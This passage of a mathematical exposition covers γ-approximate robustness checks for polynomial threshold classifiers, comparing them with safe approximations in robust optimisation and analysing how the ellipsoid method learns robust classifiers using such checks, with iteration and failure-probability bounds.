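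We can also use the check to estimate $r$. We bisect on the radius until we find two nearly equal radii where the check returns a certificate at the smaller and a perturbation at the larger. Then $r$ is more than the smaller radius and at most γ times the larger.

### Two checks with the same factor

An example with linear classifiers shows how much the middle row leaves open. These classifiers don't need an approximate check, but they make the arithmetic easy. The example has four dimensions and an adversary with a Euclidean budget of δ = 0.5. Our crude check tries a single perturbation, $z=-0.5\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, where sgn acts on each weight separately. By the sign rule for linear classifiers, this is the worst perturbation in the cube that allows every coordinate to change by up to 0.5.

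The cube contains the Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, so if the corner leaves the label unchanged, no perturbation in the ball can change it. The corner has Euclidean length $\sqrt{4\times0.25}=1$. The check therefore certifies radius 0.5 and searches up to radius 1, which makes γ = 2.

The weight vectors $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ both have Euclidean length 1. We choose the constant terms so that the same positive example scores 0.8 under each classifier. Its distance from both boundaries is then 0.8, which lies between δ and γδ. The corner lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. For $(1,0,0,0)$ this is 0.5, which leaves a score of 0.3, and the check accepts. For $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ it is 1, which leaves a score of −0.2, and the check rejects. An exact check would accept both classifiers at radius 0.5 and reject both at radius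 1.

Another check changes only one coordinate, the one with the largest absolute weight, by 1. It covers every perturbation whose absolute changes add up to at most 1. This set includes every perturbation of Euclidean length at most 0.5 and none longer than 1, so this check also has δ = 0.5 and γ = 2. It lowers the score of $(1,0,0,0)$ by 1 and that of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ by 0.5, so it reverses the corner check's answer on both classifiers. In the middle range, then, δ, γ and the distance to the boundary are not enough to predict a check's answer.

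The factor also depends on the dimension. In $n$ dimensions the corner of the cube is $\sqrt n$ times as far away as the nearest face, so the corner check has $\gamma=\sqrt n$.

### Approximating the value instead of the radius

Approximation algorithms for NP-hard maximisation problems usually stay inside the allowed set and guarantee only a fraction of the maximum value, such as 80%. This does not work for a robustness check, because the check tests whether the value crosses zero.

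The circle classifier $x_1^2+x_2^2-4.5$ and the positive example $(1,2)$ show the problem. Here

$$g(z)=-0.5+q(z),\qquad q(z)=-2z_1-4z_2-z_1^2-z_2^2.$$

With δ = 0.1, the largest value of $q$ is 0.58, at $(-0.1,-0.1)$, so $g$ reaches 0.08 and the adversary can cause an error. An algorithm that guarantees 80% of the maximum of $q$ may return $(-0.08,-0.08)$, where $q$ is about 0.467. There $g$ is about −0.033 and the label is still correct. Finding no error at this point does not rule one out elsewhere in the cube. A larger constant term would make even a 99% guarantee insufficient.

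Suppose instead that the algorithm guarantees 80% of the maximum of $g$, including the constant. Whenever that maximum is positive, 80% of it is also positive, so the algorithm finds an error. The same is true of a 1% guarantee. Such an algorithm would therefore do the job of an exact check and be just as hard to build.

For a homogeneous quadratic, one with neither linear terms nor a constant, a factor of $\gamma^2$ in value is equivalent to a factor of γ in radius, so a factor of 9 in value corresponds to a factor of 3 in radius. Let $q(z)=z^\top Az$ have maximum $M$ over the cube of radius δ, and suppose an algorithm finds a point $z$ in the cube with $q(z)\ge M/\gamma^2$. Since $q(\gamma z)=\gamma^2q(z)$, the point $\gamma z$ has value at least $M$ and size at most γδ. Conversely, if a point has size at most γδ and value at least $M$, dividing it by γ gives a point in the cube with value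 at least $M/\gamma^2$. Awasthi and colleagues use this equivalence (Remark 4.5) to connect their factor to the well-studied problem of maximising $\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}x_ix_j$ over vectors of ±1. This polynomial has no squared terms, so it is linear in each coordinate and reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner.

The equivalence fails when the polynomial has linear terms. For example, $2z-z^2$ reaches its maximum over $|z|\le1$ at $z=1$, where it equals 1, but doubling $z$ lowers the value to 0. Linear terms appear even when the classifier is homogeneous, because $(x+z)^\top A(x+z)$ contains $2x^\top Az$. Awasthi and colleagues therefore could not simply scale up the output of an existing algorithm, and their semidefinite check handles the linear part separately.

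### Additive slack and failure probability

The approximate separation oracle of Montasser and colleagues may accept points up to τ outside the perturbation set. For a cube of radius δ, this increases the radius by a factor of at most $1+\tau/\delta$, which is 1.01 when δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.001. Making τ negligible takes little extra running time, but nobody can bring γ towards 1 for quadratic classifiers with so little extra computation.

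A deterministic check that satisfies the guarantee never gives a false answer, whatever the value of γ. The factor is therefore not an error rate, and a check with γ = 2 does not get half its answers wrong. Nor does γ measure how many examples fall in the middle range, between δ and γδ from the boundary. If every example is more than γδ from the boundary, the check gives the same answers as an exact one.

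A randomised check also has a failure probability η, the chance that its optimiser fails to meet its guarantee on a given run. We can verify a returned perturbation by measuring its size and evaluating the classifier at the perturbed input, so only a certificate can be wrong. Repeating the run $k$ times with fresh randomness, and accepting the certificate only if no run finds a valid perturbation, lowers the failure probability to $\eta^k$ but does not change γ.

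### γ-approximate robust learning

Awasthi and colleagues carry the factor over from checking to learning in their Definition 3.2. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of PTFs of some fixed degree, and let Δ be its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A learning algorithm γ-approximately robustly learns $\mathcal F$ if it does the following for all positive ε, δ and η and every distribution $D$ that is robustly realisable at radius δ. From $m$ random examples, where $m$ is polynomial in Δ, 1/ε and 1/η, it outputs with probability at least 1 − η a classifier $f$ in $\mathcal F$ with

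$$\mathrm{err}_{\delta/\gamma,D}(f)\le\varepsilon,$$

and its running time is polynomial in $m$.

If some classifier in $\mathcal F$ has zero robust error at radius δ, the definition requires the learner to output a classifier $f$ with low robust error at radius δ/γ. The learner must be proper, meaning that $f$ must also belong to $\mathcal F$. Otherwise, if no classifier in $\mathcal F$ has zero robust error at radius δ, the learner may output anything. Even in the first case, the definition doesn't bound the robust error of $f$ at radii above δ/γ, so it could be 1 at radius δ.

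A guarantee of robustness at a particular radius $\delta'$ requires the data to be robustly realisable at $\gamma\delta'$. In the maximum norm, any two examples with opposite labels must then differ by more than $2\gamma\delta'$ in some coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images differ by more than 1 in any coordinate, so the guarantee can only apply at radii below $1/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 5$, the radius must be below 0.1, however well separated the two kinds of image are.

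Awasthi and colleagues describe γ as a concession to computational efficiency. A learner with unlimited time could carry out RERM exactly and keep the full radius. Tolerant learning, discussed later, also compares classifiers at two radii, but in order to reduce the number of examples needed.

### Safe approximations in robust optimisation

Robust optimisation, the study of constraints that must hold for every possible value of some uncertain data, had a similar factor well before 2019. In *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007) replace an intractable constraint with a "safe tractable approximation", a constraint that computers can handle and that only robust solutions satisfy. Write $K_\delta$ for the solutions that withstand uncertainty of size δ, and $\hat K_\delta$ for those that the approximation allows. The approximation is tight within a factor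 γ if, for every δ,

$$K_{\gamma\delta}\subseteq\hat K_\delta\subseteq K_\delta.$$

The set of classifiers that a robustness check accepts satisfies the same inclusions, because the check must accept every classifier that is robust at γδ and any classifier it accepts is robust at δ. However, a solver can search $\hat K_\delta$ directly, since it is convex and has an explicit description. A check only tests one candidate at a time, and the set it accepts need not be convex. In both cases the user may lose solutions that are robust at δ but not at γδ.

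If the approximation has no solution, the true problem may still be solvable, but the same inclusions imply that it becomes unsolvable once the uncertainty grows by the tightness factor. *Convex optimization for finite horizon robust covariance control of linear stochastic systems* (2020) draws this conclusion for a control problem. Its factor applies to a squared size, so the uncertainty set itself grows only by the factor's square root.

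Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list several known factors. When the constraint bounds the Euclidean length of a vector, the approximation is exact for an ellipsoid of uncertain data and tight within π/2 for a box. A case closer to robust learning has a quadratic dependence on the uncertain data $z$:

$$z^\top\Gamma z+2\beta^\top z\le\kappa\quad\text{for all allowed }z,$$

where Γ, β and κ depend linearly on the unknowns, apart from constants. If the allowed set is an intersection of ellipsoids centred at zero, possibly unbounded in some directions, the standard semidefinite approximation is tight within $2\ln(6R)$, where $R$ is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that define them.

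Quadratic classifiers fit this form. For $f(x)=x^\top Ax+b^\top x+c$, the requirement $y\,f(x+z)\ge1$ becomes

$$-y\,z^\top Az-y\,(2Ax+b)^\top z\ \le\ y\,f(x)-1,$$

and the cube is the intersection of $n$ slabs $|z_i|\le\delta$, each given by a matrix of rank 1. So $R=n$, and one semidefinite program finds a classifier that is robust on the training set at radius δ/γ, with γ = 2 ln(6n), whenever one exists at radius δ. For an image of 784 pixels, this γ is about 17. The factor that Awasthi and colleagues obtain grows more slowly, as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

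Awasthi and colleagues contrast their work with classical robust optimisation, which they say typically aims to bound the probability of violating each constraint while achieving the best objective. That description fits only part of the field. The tightness factor of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski involves no probabilities and already measures the loss in units of the perturbation radius.

### Inexact worst-case oracles

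Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, alternate between solving a problem for a finite list of scenarios and searching for a new scenario in which the solution violates a constraint. Their approximate oracle can be any optimisation heuristic, such as a local search from random starting points. It stays inside the uncertainty set, so every violation it finds is real, but it may underestimate the worst value. The user keeps the full radius, but the method can stop too early, and Mutapcic and Boyd acknowledge that the final solution is then not certified to be robust.

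A known bound on the underestimate can restore the certificate. In an antenna problem, Mutapcic and Boyd evaluate the worst gain along 36 directions in the complex plane and show that the true worst gain is at most 0.76% higher. The designer is minimising the gain, so a 0.76% error matters little. In classification, the same relative error could cause the check to miss a misclassified input.

*Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, by Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014), allows an additive error instead. If the oracle finds the worst value to within τ, and a solver for the problem with fixed data is also accurate to within τ, then with high probability their second algorithm either returns a solution that violates no constraint by more than 4τ or correctly reports that no robust solution exists. The number of solver calls grows as $1/\tau^2$. The error loosens the constraints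 but leaves the radius unchanged. For a classifier required to satisfy $y\,f(x+z)\ge1$, a violation of 4τ causes no misclassification if τ is below ¼, because the score keeps its sign.

The hard part is finding such an oracle. Ben-Tal and colleagues have one for quadratics over a Euclidean ball, where the maximisation is a trust-region problem and fast algorithms exist. Over a cube, the maximisation is NP-hard, and a guarantee at the full radius would require a sufficiently small τ.

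### Approximate separation in linear programming

The separation problem for a linear program with exponentially many constraints is often NP-hard. Fleischer, Goemans and colleagues, in *Tight Approximation Algorithms for Maximum General Assignment Problems*, study how to pack items into bins for the greatest total value. In the dual program, each bin $i$ has a price $q_i$ and each item $j$ a price $\lambda_j$. For every set of items that fits in bin $i$, $q_i$ must be at least the total value of the set minus the prices of its items. Checking these constraints for one bin means finding the set that maximizes this difference, which can be a knapsack problem.

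Suppose an algorithm always finds a set with at least a fraction β of the best set's value. If the value of the set it finds exceeds $q_i$, that set identifies a violated constraint. Otherwise the best set has value at most $q_i/\beta$, so raising $q_i$ to $q_i/\beta$ satisfies every constraint for bin $i$. The dual program minimises the sum of its variables, and this change raises that sum by a factor of at most 1/β. Fleischer and colleagues thus solve the program to within a factor arbitrarily close to β. *Approximation Algorithms for Optimal Hopsets* (2025) uses the same repair on a graph problem, multiplying a solution that nearly satisfies the constraints by 1 + ε, which raises the objective by the same factor.

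Robust learning has no counterpart to this repair. Multiplying all the coefficients of a classifier by a positive number changes none of its labels, and raising the constant term helps the positive examples but hurts the negative ones. Robust learning also has no objective whose value could be approximated instead, so the approximation factor applies to the radius.

Approximate separation must also avoid discarding good solutions. In *Fault Tolerant Max-Cut* (2021), the oracle can be wrong only on the last call of a run, when it reports an infeasible point as feasible. Every earlier answer is a constraint that the point violates, so no cut removes a feasible point. A robustness check run at radius δ can lead to a cut that does. In the four-dimensional example, the corner check at radius 0.5 rejects $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ with a perturbation of size 1, and the resulting cut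 removes a classifier that is robust at 0.5. If the learner runs the check at δ/γ, every perturbation the check returns has size at most δ, so no cut can remove a classifier robust at δ.

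## Running the ellipsoid method with an approximate check

Awasthi and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that a polynomial-time algorithm γ-approximately robustly learns any class of PTFs with a property they call γ-factor admissibility. The algorithm is the ellipsoid method, with the approximate check at radius δ/γ in place of a separation oracle. If the class contains a classifier with zero empirical robust error at radius δ, the method finds one with zero empirical robust error at radius δ/γ.

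### The convex program

For a training set $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, Awasthi and colleagues look for a polynomial $g$ with $\mathrm{sgn}(g)\in\mathcal F$, together with auxiliary numbers $r_1,\dots,r_m$, such that for every $i$

$$y_i\,g(x_i)>r_i,\qquad r_i\ \ge\ \max_{\|z\|_\infty\le\delta}\,y_i\big(g(x_i)-g(x_i+z)\big).$$

The right-hand side of the second constraint is the largest drop in the signed score $y_ig(x_i)$ that the adversary can cause. This drop cannot be negative because $z=0$ is allowed, so the first constraint also forces the correct label. Both constraints are convex in the coefficients and the $r_i$, because the second is one linear inequality for each $z$.

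The circle classifier $x_1^2+x_2^2-4.5$ gives the positive example $(1,2)$ a score of 0.5. At radius 0.05 the adversary can lower the score by 0.295, to 0.205, so any $r$ with $0.295 \le r < 0.5$ works. At radius 0.1 the drop is 0.58, which exceeds the score, so no $r$ works.

In general a suitable $r_i$ exists exactly when the drop is smaller than the score. The score minus the largest drop is the lowest score that the adversary can reach, so we can eliminate the $r_i$ and write the program as

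$$\min_{\|z\|_\infty\le\delta}\,y_i\,g(x_i+z)>0\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

This condition defined the convex set $K$ of robust coefficient vectors, and Awasthi and colleagues state the program in this form in the conference version of their paper. Eliminating the $r_i$ also saves a lot of time, because the iteration bound of the ellipsoid method grows with the square of the number of unknowns. With 66 coefficients and 1,000 examples, keeping the $r_i$ would raise the number of unknowns from 66 to 1,066 and make its square 261 times as large.

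### Admissible classes

A class $\mathcal F$ of PTFs is γ-factor admissible if it meets three conditions.

1. If $\mathrm{sgn}(f)$ and $\mathrm{sgn}(g)$ belong to $\mathcal F$, so does $\mathrm{sgn}(af+bg+c)$ for all real numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$.
2. If $\mathrm{sgn}(g(x))$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, so does $\mathrm{sgn}(g(x+b))$ for every fixed vector $b$.
3. A polynomial-time algorithm takes any polynomial $g$ of the class and any radius $\rho$, and returns a point $\hat z$ with $\|\hat z\|_\infty\le\gamma\rho$ and $g(\hat z)\ge\max_{\|z\|_\infty\le\rho}g(z)$.

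The first condition makes the polynomials of the class a linear space, which keeps $K$ convex. A class of polynomials with at most ten non-zero coefficients would fail here, since the average of two of them can have twenty. The third condition supplies the optimiser behind the robustness check. To check an example, we have to maximise $-y_ig(x_i+z)$ over $z$, and the first two conditions guarantee that this polynomial, a shifted copy of $g$ with its sign possibly flipped, is still one that the optimiser can handle. (In the conference version the optimiser must work around any point $x$, so there the separate condition on shifts is redundant.)

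Awasthi and colleagues note that the PTFs of any fixed degree satisfy the first two conditions, but that homogeneous polynomials fail the second, because shifting $x^2$ by 1 gives $x^2+2x+1$, which is not homogeneous. They also fail the first, because of the constant $c$. The algorithm below still learns homogeneous quadratics, because they form a linear space and an optimiser for general quadratics can handle their shifted copies. The three conditions are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary.

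A smaller class may have a smaller factor. Consider the quadratics without cross terms,

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n\big(a_jx_j^2+b_jx_j\big)+c,$$

whose boundaries include all ellipsoids with axes parallel to the coordinate axes. They satisfy the first two conditions. Over a cube, each coordinate of $z$ appears in its own one-variable quadratic, which reaches its maximum at an end of the interval or at its vertex. The optimiser is therefore exact, and the theorem gives γ = 1, even though the check for general quadratics is NP-hard. In exchange, the realisability assumption becomes stronger, because a quadratic without cross terms must now be robust at δ on the whole distribution.

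### The algorithm

The current candidate $w$ is the coefficient vector of $g$. Let $h_i(z)=-y_i\,g(x_i+z)$, which is positive when the perturbation $z$ causes an error on example $i$. Let $T$ be the largest number of cuts we allow.

1. Start with a ball large enough for the search, and take its centre as the first candidate.
2. Compute $y_i\langle w,\psi(x_i)\rangle$ for every training example. If one of these values is not positive, set $a=-y_i\psi(x_i)$ and go to step 5.
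3. Run the optimiser on each $h_i$ with radius δ/γ. It returns a point $\hat z_i$ with $\|\hat z_i\|_\infty\le\gamma\cdot\delta/\gamma=\delta$.
4. If $h_i(\hat z_i)<0$ for every $i$, stop and output $\mathrm{sgn}(g)$. Otherwise choose an $i$ with $h_i(\hat z_i)\ge0$ and set $a=-y_i\psi(x_i+\hat z_i)$.
5. Keep the half of the ellipsoid where $a^\top(w'-w)\le0$, enclose it in the smallest ellipsoid, and take the new centre as the candidate. After $T$ cuts, stop and report failure. Otherwise go back to step 2.

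(In the conference version, the proof sketch has the optimiser work on $y_ig(x_i+z)$. Since it maximises, the polynomial needs a minus sign.)

The robustness check would also catch a wrong label, because $z=0$ lies in every cube. Testing the labels first is still worthwhile because each label test takes only $N$ multiplications, whereas each robustness check for quadratic classifiers involves solving a semidefinite program. One violated constraint is enough for a cut, so the algorithm can stop at the first error. Only an iteration that ends in acceptance has to run all $m$ checks.

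### Valid cuts and safe acceptance

The proof uses two facts. The first is that no cut removes a classifier that is robust at δ. Suppose the algorithm cuts at the candidate $w$ because of a perturbation $\hat z$ of example $i$. Then $y_i\langle w,\psi(x_i+\hat z)\rangle\le0$, so $a^\top w\ge0$. Any $w'$ in $K$ is robust to $\hat z$, because $\hat z$ has size at most δ, so $y_i\langle w',\psi(x_i+\hat z)\rangle>0$ and $a^\top w'<0$. Therefore $a^\top(w'-w)<0$, and $w'$ lies in the half that the algorithm keeps. The same argument with $\hat z=0$ covers cuts made because $w$ misclassifies an unperturbed example.

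The second fact is that acceptance certifies robustness at δ/γ on the whole sample. If the algorithm stops in step 4, the guarantee of the optimiser gives, for every $i$,

$$\max_{\|z\|_\infty\le\delta/\gamma}h_i(z)\ \le\ h_i(\hat z_i)\ <\ 0.$$

So $y_ig(x_i+z)>0$ for every example and every perturbation of size at most δ/γ, and the empirical robust error at that radius is zero.

For the circle, the nearest error to $(1,2)$ is 0.086 away in the maximum norm. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 2, the algorithm runs the check at radius 0.05, and either answer is correct because 0.086 lies between 0.05 and 0.1. The check may return $(-0.1,-0.1)$, which gives a valid cut. It may instead certify the example, and if the other examples also pass, the algorithm outputs the circle, which is robust at 0.05, as the theorem requires, but not at 0.1.

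When the check rejects a candidate, the hyperplane separates it from the classifiers that are robust at δ. When the check accepts a candidate, that candidate belongs to the larger set of classifiers that are robust at δ/γ. The check is therefore not a separation oracle for any single convex set. The set of accepted candidates may not be convex, but the volume argument only requires $K$ to stay inside the ellipsoid.

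Running the same check at δ would break the first fact. Suppose the adversary has a Euclidean budget of 0.4 in the two-example problem from the section on linear classifiers, where $(1,1)$ is positive and $(-2,1)$ is negative. The corner check has γ = √2 in two dimensions. At radius 0.4, it rejects the classifier $(2,-1)$ using the perturbation $(-0.4,0.4)$, whose length of 0.57 exceeds the budget, and returns the inequality $0.6w_1+1.4w_2>0$. Every classifier with $w_1>0$ and $w_2/w_1$ between −0.54 and −0.43 is robust at 0.4 but violates this inequality. At radius $0.4/\sqrt2$, the same check accepts $(2,-1)$.

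The factor γ does not compound over the iterations, because every cut is exactly valid. The learner loses this factor only once, at acceptance. *Approximation Algorithms for Optimal Hopsets* uses the same reasoning for linear programs, where the approximate solution of one program serves as the oracle for another. The true feasible region satisfies the approximate constraints, so it stays in the search space. Additive errors can also be harmless. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov's work, errors in the cuts do not accumulate in Vaidya's cutting-plane method.

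### The failure probability

If the check is randomised, it can fail, and a run of the algorithm uses it up to $mT$ times. Awasthi and colleagues set the failure probability of each check to $\eta/(mT)$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one check fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $\eta$. The candidates depend on earlier answers, but each check draws fresh random numbers, so its failure probability is the same whatever happened before.

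A slightly weaker requirement, a failure probability of at most $\eta/T$ per check, is enough if the algorithm verifies each returned perturbation before it cuts. A failed check then cannot produce an invalid cut. It can only do harm by letting the algorithm accept a candidate that is not robust at δ/γ. Such a candidate has an error within δ/γ of some example, and the algorithm accepts it only if the check on that example fails. The probability that an iteration goes wrong is therefore at most the failure probability of a single check.

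The saving is small because repeating a check lowers its failure probability exponentially. If a single run fails half the time, and $m=1000$, $T=100{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$, then a failure probability of $\eta/(mT)$ takes 34 repetitions per check, and $\eta/T$ takes 24.

### How many iterations

Awasthi and colleagues introduce $T(m,n)$ as a polynomial upper bound on the number of iterations without deriving it. The volume argument gives $2N^2\ln(R/r)$, but the radius $r$ of the ball inside $K$ can be arbitrarily small for fixed $m$ and $n$, so this bound can be arbitrarily large. If a positive example lies at $\delta+s$ on a line and a negative one at $-(\delta+s)$, a robust linear classifier must place its boundary between $-s$ and $s$. $K$ therefore shrinks to nothing as $s$ approaches zero, even though there are still only two examples in one dimension.

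Using the oracle differently would not avoid this in general. Dadush and colleagues prove that when a deterministic algorithm solves linear optimisation problems through a separation oracle, the number of calls it needs cannot be bounded in terms of the dimension alone. The bound must also depend on some property of the data or the solutions, and the simplest such property is a margin.

Assume that some coefficient vector $w^*$ of length at most 1 has margin τ on all perturbed points, and that the features have length at most $M$ there:

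$$y_i\langle w^*,\psi(x_i+z)\rangle\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\|\psi(x_i+z)\|_2\le M\qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and all } \|z\|_\infty\le\delta.$$

Let $w$ be any vector within $\tau/(2M)$ of $w^*$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$y_i\langle w,\psi(x_i+z)\rangle\ \ge\ \tau-\|w-w^*\|_2\,M\ \ge\ \frac{\tau}{2}>0.$$

So $K$ contains the whole ball of radius $r=\tau/(2M)$ around $w^*$. The same inequality shows that τ is at most $M$, so $r$ is at most ½, and a starting ball of radius $R=2$ around the origin contains the smaller ball. The algorithm accepts a candidate within about

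$$T=2N^2\ln\frac{2MR}{\tau}=2N^2\ln\frac{4M}{\tau}$$

iterations.

A general quadratic in ten variables has 66 coefficients. Let $M=100$, which covers perturbed points of Euclidean length up to 9.9, and let $\tau=0.01$. Then $4M/\tau=40{,}000$, its natural logarithm is 10.597, and $T=2\cdot66^2\cdot10.597$, or about 92,300. $T$ depends on $M$ and $\tau$ only through the logarithm of $M/\tau$, so rescaling the features does not change it.

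The number of coefficients, $N$, matters far more. For quadratics in $n$ variables, $N$ is about $n^2/2$, so the number of iterations grows as $n^4$. Each update of the ellipsoid takes about $N^2$ operations, which is also of order $n^4$, so the updates together take on the order of $n^8$ operations, times the logarithm. The method also makes up to $mT$ checks. The total is polynomial in $m$, $n$ and $\ln(M/\tau)$.

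### Bit length in place of a margin

A limit on the number of bits in the data can replace the margin, at least for linear classifiers. If the adversary is limited to a cube, the worst perturbation is always at a corner, so $K$ is a polyhedron with one inequality for each corner of each example's cube. There are $m2^n$ inequalities, but each takes only about as many bits as one example and δ together. Dadush and colleagues explain that Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver needed to bound only the length of each inequality, not the number of inequalities.

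Dadush and colleagues improve on this by measuring the difficulty of the constraints geometrically, roughly as the smallest angle between one constraint's normal vector and the span of a set of other, linearly independent normals. If the coefficients are integers of size at most $B$, their algorithm finds an exact solution with $O(N^3\log(NB))$ oracle calls, without requiring the user to supply a starting ball or an estimate of the angle. However, their measure is positive only if the normals point in finitely many directions. Linear classifiers with perturbations in a cube satisfy this, because the check can always return a corner. For quadratic classifiers, the worst perturbation may lie anywhere in the cube, and the directions form a continuum.

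Bit length still gives a margin for quadratics if we assume a short solution as well as short data. Suppose that some robust $w^*$, the examples and δ each take at most $b$ bits. For each example, the lowest score in the cube is the minimum of a quadratic with rational coefficients. Among the points where the minimum occurs, choose one on a face of the lowest possible dimension. Its coordinates are the only solution of a system of linear equations, so they are rational numbers whose length is polynomial in $b$ and $n$. The lowest score is then a positive rational number of polynomial length, so it is at least $2^{-p}$ for some polynomial $p$ in $b$ and $n$. This lower bound is a margin, so $T$ is polynomial in $N$ and $b$.

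The published proof does not show that data of short bit length always allow a robust quadratic of short bit length. Montasser and colleagues avoid the corresponding question for linear classifiers by letting $b$ bound the bit length of the solutions as well as the data. Definition 3.2 of Awasthi and colleagues requires time polynomial in $m$ alone, so Theorem 5.2, read literally with arbitrary real inputs, needs an additional assumption about margin or bit length. This assumption is mild because the bound depends on the margin only through its logarithm.

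### Running time in practice

With 1,000 examples, the ten-variable problem may need up to 92 million checks, which would take nearly eleven days at a hundredth of a second each. For quadratics on 28-by-28 images, $N$ is 308,505. The ellipsoid's matrix then has 95 billion entries, and the bound with the same $M/\tau$ is about 2 trillion iterations. Awasthi and colleagues report no experiments with this learner, only experiments on attacks against neural networks. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) notes that interior-point methods have largely replaced the ellipsoid method in practice. However, these methods normally work with an explicit description of the constraints, which a check alone does not supply.

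Newer cutting-plane methods need fewer checks than the ellipsoid method. In *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization*, Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2020) attribute the ellipsoid method's slowness to its keeping only an ellipsoid, which loosely approximates all past cuts. Vaidya's method instead keeps a polytope formed by a well-chosen subset of the cuts. With $\kappa=NR/r$, the methods compare as follows, up to constant factors.

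| Method | Oracle calls | Other arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | $N^2\log\kappa$ | $N^4\log\kappa$ |
| Vaidya (1989) | $N\log\kappa$ | $N^{3.373}\log\kappa$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | $N\log\kappa$ | $N^3\log\kappa$ |

For the ten-variable example, $N\ln\kappa$ is about 980, compared with 92,300 iterations of the ellipsoid method. This comparison favors the newer methods because it leaves out their constants. In Bubeck's analysis of Vaidya's method, adding a cut raises the measure of progress by at least $\sqrt\epsilon/20$ and dropping one lowers it by at most ε, where ε is a small constant of the method. For any ε, the guaranteed gain per pair of steps is therefore at most about 0.0006, so the proved bound for 66 coefficients exceeds a million steps. Actual runs may be much faster. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) points out that every method of this kind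 also needs memory and arithmetic at least quadratic in the dimension at each iteration.

The two facts about cuts and acceptance do not depend on the ellipsoid method, so a learner can use the same check with simpler algorithms. The perceptron, a classic method for linear classifiers, starts from $w=0$ and adds $y_i\psi(x_i+\hat z_i)$ to $w$ whenever the check finds an error. The returned perturbation has size at most δ, so $w^*$ has margin τ there, and each update raises $\langle w,w^*\rangle$ by at least τ. Each update also raises $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $M^2$, because $w$ had a score of zero or the wrong sign at that point. After $k$ updates,

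$$k\tau\ \le\ \langle w,w^*\rangle\ \le\ \|w\|_2\ \le\ M\sqrt k,$$

so there can be at most $(M/\tau)^2$ updates before the algorithm accepts. For $M/\tau=10{,}000$ this is 100 million, far worse than 92,300, but the bound does not depend on the number of coefficients, and the algorithm stores only one vector. For the images it is about 20,000 times smaller than the ellipsoid bound. With 66 coefficients and $M/\tau=100$, the perceptron needs at most 10,000 updates, compared with about 52,200 iterations of the ellipsoid method.

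Another option is the alternating scheme of Mutapcic and Boyd, in which the learner refits the classifier each round to a growing list of perturbations. They prove a bound on the number of rounds that is exponential in the dimension, but report that about ten rounds are typical. In a design problem with 40 antennas, they had a very good solution after 10 rounds and reached their tolerance after 20. In robust learning, the bound improves if the learner always picks the shortest $w$ that gives every listed point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Each round then raises $\|w\|_2^2$ by at least $1/M^2$, and $\|w\|_2^2$ never exceeds $1/\tau^2$, so there are again at most $(M/\tau)^2$ rounds. If a γ-approximate check at radius δ/γ replaces their heuristic one, the final classifier is certified at radius δ/γ.

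### When the iterations run out

Jiang and colleagues define the feasibility problem as finding a point of $K$ or proving that $K$ contains no ball of a given radius. The learner has the same two outcomes. If the algorithm makes more than $2N^2\ln(4M/\tau)$ cuts without accepting a candidate, the ellipsoid has become smaller than a ball of radius $\tau/(2M)$. Since no cut removes any part of $K$, no coefficient vector of length at most 1 can have margin τ on all perturbations of size up to δ. This is certain even if the check is randomised, as long as the algorithm verifies each perturbation before it cuts.

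A robust classifier with a smaller margin might still exist. If the learner doesn't know the margin in advance, it can continue, because the cuts do not depend on τ. In the ten-variable example, every 20,060 further iterations lower the excluded margin by a factor of ten. To keep the total failure probability at most η without fixing $T$, the check can use a failure probability of $\eta/(t(t+1))$ in iteration $t$, since these values add up to at most η. If the data are known to be robustly realisable with a solution of at most $b$ bits, the search must end within the corresponding polynomial bound.

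If the algorithm accepts a candidate, the sample is robustly separable at δ/γ. It may not be separable at δ, because the algorithm can accept a candidate that is robust only at δ/γ even when $K$ is empty. If the algorithm fails, the sample is not robustly separable at δ with margin τ. When the sample is separable at δ/γ but not at δ, either result is possible.

The cuts can also supply a proof of failure that someone else can check without repeating the run. Dadush and colleagues, building on work by Burrell and Todd from 1985, show how to extract one from the ellipsoid method. When the ellipsoid has a small enough volume, it must be thin in the direction of one of the returned cuts, and a closed formula then gives non-negative weights $\lambda_j$ under which the cuts nearly cancel. In robust learning, each cut comes from a perturbed training point $x_j+z_j$. Scale the weights to add up to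 1, and suppose that

$$\Big\|\sum_j\lambda_j\,y_j\,\psi(x_j+z_j)\Big\|_2<\tau.$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, $\sum_j\lambda_jy_j\langle w,\psi(x_j+z_j)\rangle$ is below τ for every vector $w$ of length at most 1. A $w$ with margin τ would make this sum at least τ, so no such $w$ exists. The simplest certificate uses two examples with opposite labels. If a positive example at 0 and a negative one at 0.5 can each move by 0.3, both can reach 0.25. With weights of ½ each, their signed feature vectors then sum to zero, which rules out every classifier at that radius, whatever its margin.

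## From zero robust error on the sample to a bound on new data

The ellipsoid learner outputs a classifier that no perturbation of size up to δ/γ can fool on any training example. Definition 3.2 also requires robust error of at most ε on the distribution that produced the examples. Zero robust error on the sample does not guarantee this, because the learner used that sample to choose the classifier. Awasthi and colleagues therefore use a bound that holds for every classifier in the class at once, including the one the learner picks. Their justification of the bound has a gap for polynomials of degree two or higher. The gap can be filled, but the proof then requires a larger sample.

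### The uniform bound and the sample size

Let Δ be the VC dimension of the class $\mathcal F$, and fix a radius ρ. Lemma 3.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − η over $m$ random examples,

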